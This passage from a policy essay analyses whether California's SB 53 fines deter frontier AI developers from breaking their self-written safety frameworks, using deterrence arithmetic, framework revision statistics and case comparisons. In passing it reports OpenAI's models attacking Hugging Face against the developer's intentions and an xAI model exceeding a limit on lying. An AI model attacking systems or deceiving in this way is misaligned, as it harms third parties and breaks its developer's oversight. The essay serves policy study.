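A delay might hurt a leading company much more than the lost sales would. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's stock-market filing to mean that the company believes it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve itself. A company that believes this will worry more about losing a month of research than a month of revenue. By his count, Anthropic also had $131 billion on hand, which is 131,000 times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation.

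The total fine could be larger if a court found many violations, since SB 53 doesn't define what counts as one violation. Fortune reported that the total might also depend on how long a company failed to comply, but the penalty clause, as reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, mentions only severity. If each day of a month-long breach counted as a separate violation, the maximum would be $30 million, well short of $83 million. If the firm broke three promises every day for a month and each counted separately, the maximum would be $90 million, slightly more than $83 million if the court imposed it in full.

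A law can also provide for court orders. An order that took the model off the market for a month would cancel most of the gain from releasing it early, whatever the fine. New York's June 2025 text allowed such orders. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines, though the attorney general might seek an order under the Unfair Competition Law, as he has against OpenAI.

### Lost customers, lawsuits and departing staff

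A company that breaks its promise may not only be fined but also lose customers, face lawsuits, and lose researchers who joined because of its safety record. The table shows how large these other losses would have to be, on top of a $1 million fine, to make the firm in the example keep its promise.

| Chance that the firm suffers the fine and the other losses | Other losses needed | Share of annual revenue |
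| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | $82 million | 0.8% |
| 50% | $166 million | 1.7% |
| 25% | $332 million | 3.3% |
| 10% | $832 million | 8.3% |

If the firm were sure that everyone would find out, fear of losing about one customer in 120 for a year would be enough. If the chance of everyone finding out were 10%, the firm would have to fear losing a month's revenue.

A breach that leaves no public trace probably has a low chance of discovery under SB 53, which Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised for its lack of verification. An annual audit like Illinois's would help even though the fines remain small. If an audit raised the chance of discovery from 10% to nearly 100%, the losses beyond the fine needed to deter a breach would fall by about 90%.

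The formula wrongly treats the fine and the other losses as equally likely. A company can lose customers over an accusation that nobody proves in court. But customers mostly choose a model for its price and abilities, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI lost many customers over GPT-5.3-Codex.

### How liability affects the wording

When a developer decides what to promise, it doesn't know whether the promise will become expensive to keep. Suppose the firm in the example sees a 20% chance that it will. If it does, the firm will keep or break the promise, whichever is cheaper.

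If a $1 million fine were certain and the firm faced no other losses, it would break the promise. Writing the promise would then cost 20% of $1 million, or $200,000 on average. If the firm instead faced a 50% chance of a $300 million fine, breaking the promise would cost $150 million on average, so it would keep the promise at a cost of $83 million. Writing the promise would then cost about $17 million on average. A firm that expected $5 million in goodwill from a specific promise would write it under the weaker law but not under the stronger one.

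Larger fines for broken promises also do little when a framework is vague, because a breach is hard to prove. If the state had only a 2% chance of proving that Developer B had failed to "consider appropriate measures", a $300 million fine would cost B $6 million on average. The fine would have to exceed $4 billion for B to choose the delay. The EU's fines avoid much of this problem because the AI Act's duty to mitigate risk applies regardless of what a developer has promised.

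A developer can also rewrite a promise before breaking it. SB 53 allows this, so the only harm is to the company's reputation. If that harm is small, the size of the fine hardly matters.

Past revisions suggest that a self-written framework often constrains its developer only slightly. *Silent Revision* compares 12 pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven developers. Among material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document or a non-binding section. The developers also added 173 new commitments. When those additions are counted, the weakenings, removals and moves made up just under half of all material changes.

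Readers who relied on developers' explanations would have missed many of the changes. In the eight revisions that came with some explanation, developers omitted 30% of the material changes from it. For another 34%, they indicated the kind of commitment that had changed, but not how. Developers failed to clearly identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Even Anthropic's long explanation of its February rewrite omitted 27 of the 86 material changes, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. The percentages are approximate because only language models independently checked the author's coding.

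Anthropic's legal document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, is harder still to follow. The company revised it three times between December 2025 and July 2026, and in March it changed the risk tiers in all four categories. It has withdrawn the earlier texts, so outsiders cannot check its published list of changes. An outsider who suspected a breach in April would struggle to show what Anthropic had promised at the time.

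### Did SB 53 make promises vaguer?

After SB 53 took effect, the share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them fell slightly, from 78% to 72%. If liability led companies to weaken their commitments, that share should have risen. But twelve revisions are too few to establish an effect in either direction, and some of the documents, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, were not the ones the companies used to comply with SB 53.

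xAI is the clearest example of a retreat. Its framework of December 30, 2025, two days before the law took effect, still contained the 50% limit on lying in an honesty test. Six months later xAI replaced the number with general criteria for acceptable risk. Liability may have been the reason, but the new wording also resembles the EU's Code of Practice, so xAI may have been trying to satisfy European officials.

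*Silent Revision* found no published explanation for xAI's revision. If xAI is a large developer under SB 53 and did not publish a justification elsewhere, it probably broke the 30-day rule.

Other companies made their frameworks vaguer before they had any SB 53 liability to avoid. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI had already changed "would" to "may" throughout its framework by August 2025. A month later, Google DeepMind loosened its threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. The old version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, and the new one referred only to "historical rates". Google published the change a week before Newsom signed SB 53, so it might have been preparing for the law, but neither company faced a fine for breaking the old wording.

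Meta's framework became more detailed after the law took effect, so fear of liability evidently did not stop the company from writing more. The April 2026 version added 57 commitments. It also replaced the rule against releasing high-risk models with one that allows release if strong evidence shows that the safeguards withstand attack. Meta disclosed this change in a changelog.

The best evidence that liability affects wording is still that Anthropic and OpenAI left their stricter promises out of their compliance documents.

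### Reasons to promise something definite

A company can also benefit from making a specific promise. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or their relations with regulators. Public rankings make it easy for outsiders to compare developers. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade. The index covers much more than frameworks, so Meta's longer document may not explain its rise.

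Investors also have reason to care. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its filing to risks. One is that its models might develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place, which could lead to safety incidents, government intervention and a damaged reputation. An investor worried about this might prefer a company with definite safeguards. But Mowshowitz thought Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the filing, which suggests that the company did not expect promises of such sacrifices to attract shareholders.

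Insurers and business customers can more easily assess a specific safeguard than a promise to act appropriately. A developer sued for negligence can cite a precise framework that it followed as evidence of care. Developer B would have much less evidence to cite. However, a precise promise that the company broke would help the plaintiff.

A company that is honest about problems takes a similar risk. As Boone reports, the complaint against OpenAI also cites the company's own November finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

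A safe harbor could reduce this risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes reduced penalties or immunity for companies that find their own violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and fix them, with exceptions for some serious or bad-faith cases. Companies would then risk less by making specific promises. A safe harbor would hardly matter under SB 53 alone, because it would save a company at most $1 million per violation. It would be more useful alongside EU-sized fines or if it also limited other lawsuits, although reducing penalties too much would weaken the incentive to keep the promises.

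### The cases side by side

| Case | How specific was the promise? | Who noticed the breach or change? | What followed? | Did conduct change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic drops its pause promise, 2026 | Specific, with an exit | Anthropic announced it | Criticism, but no legal action | More risk reporting, and a voluntary pause on releases nine months later |
| xAI exceeds its limit on lying, 2025 | A number | The Midas Project and other critics | xAI said the limit did not apply, and later removed it | No sign of it |
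| Google updates a reasoning mode, 2026 | Vague: new tests after "meaningful" gains | The Midas Project | Google changed its explanation | Unclear |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | Fairly specific, with one disputed phrase | The Midas Project | A public dispute, but no known state action | Not visibly until after the Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI's models attack Hugging Face, 2026 | Definite in the voluntary policy, looser in the legal document | Hugging Face | Criticism, an investigation and a lawsuit | Yes, within weeks |
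| American privacy policies | Varied | The Federal Trade Commission | Settlements with lasting duties | Probably, at companies that settled |
| British slavery statements | Companies could report doing nothing | Parliamentary and academic reviewers | No court action by 2019 | Little evidence of it |
| Factories' plans to use fewer toxic chemicals | Self-written plans, not always binding | Mainly the factories' own managers | Changes inside the factories | Yes, reported pollution fell further than elsewhere |
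| Los Angeles restaurant grades | None: inspectors set the standard | Diners | Less revenue for lower grades | Inspection scores rose, but nobody has shown that illness fell |

The AI cases fit the arithmetic fairly well. Outsiders quickly spotted possible breaches of specific promises, but no developer is known to have paid a fine for breaking its framework. xAI removed its number, and OpenAI left the line about misalignment safeguards out of its compliance document. Specific wording led companies to explain themselves, but there is little sign that it led them to keep their promises.

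The two OpenAI cases are the most useful to compare because they involve the same framework and the same danger, that a model with strong hacking skills would act against its developer's intentions. In February, OpenAI answered its critics by defending its reading of the framework. After the July attack, it paused some training within weeks and announced costly new monitoring.

The attack is therefore a better explanation for the change than the framework. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had done its work on misaligned models "since the Hugging Face incident". The state sued in November, too late to have caused the August changes, though OpenAI may have expected a lawsuit. But OpenAI also cited Astra's possible Critical rating, so the framework may have influenced how it responded.

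Anthropic's November pause does not fit the simple model. The company faced no fine for continuing, and Mowshowitz had concluded from its filing a month earlier that it would not slow down on its own. Its leaders were responding to public criticism, but they may also have feared the danger itself, which the formula leaves out. A company can behave better than its enforceable promises require, but outsiders cannot rely on this when its leaders are less worried.

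In the older industries, conduct improved most clearly where readers could act on the disclosed information or where improving cost little. For AI developers, disclosure alone is probably most effective at prompting inexpensive precautions that managers had overlooked, and least effective at getting them to delay an important model by a month.

SB 53 could partly copy the lasting duties in privacy settlements by delaying any change that weakens a framework. If a weaker version took effect 60 days after publication, keeping the original promise until then would cost the firm in the example about $167 million, twice the cost of keeping it for a month. The firm could still break the promise and pay the fine, so the delay would work only with larger penalties.

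*Silent Revision* proposes a milder rule that would require developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment. This would make weakened commitments easier to notice and put little burden on companies that aren't weakening theirs. Neither rule would affect a developer whose original framework promised almost nothing, and a delay on weakening promises would give new developers another reason to start with weak ones.
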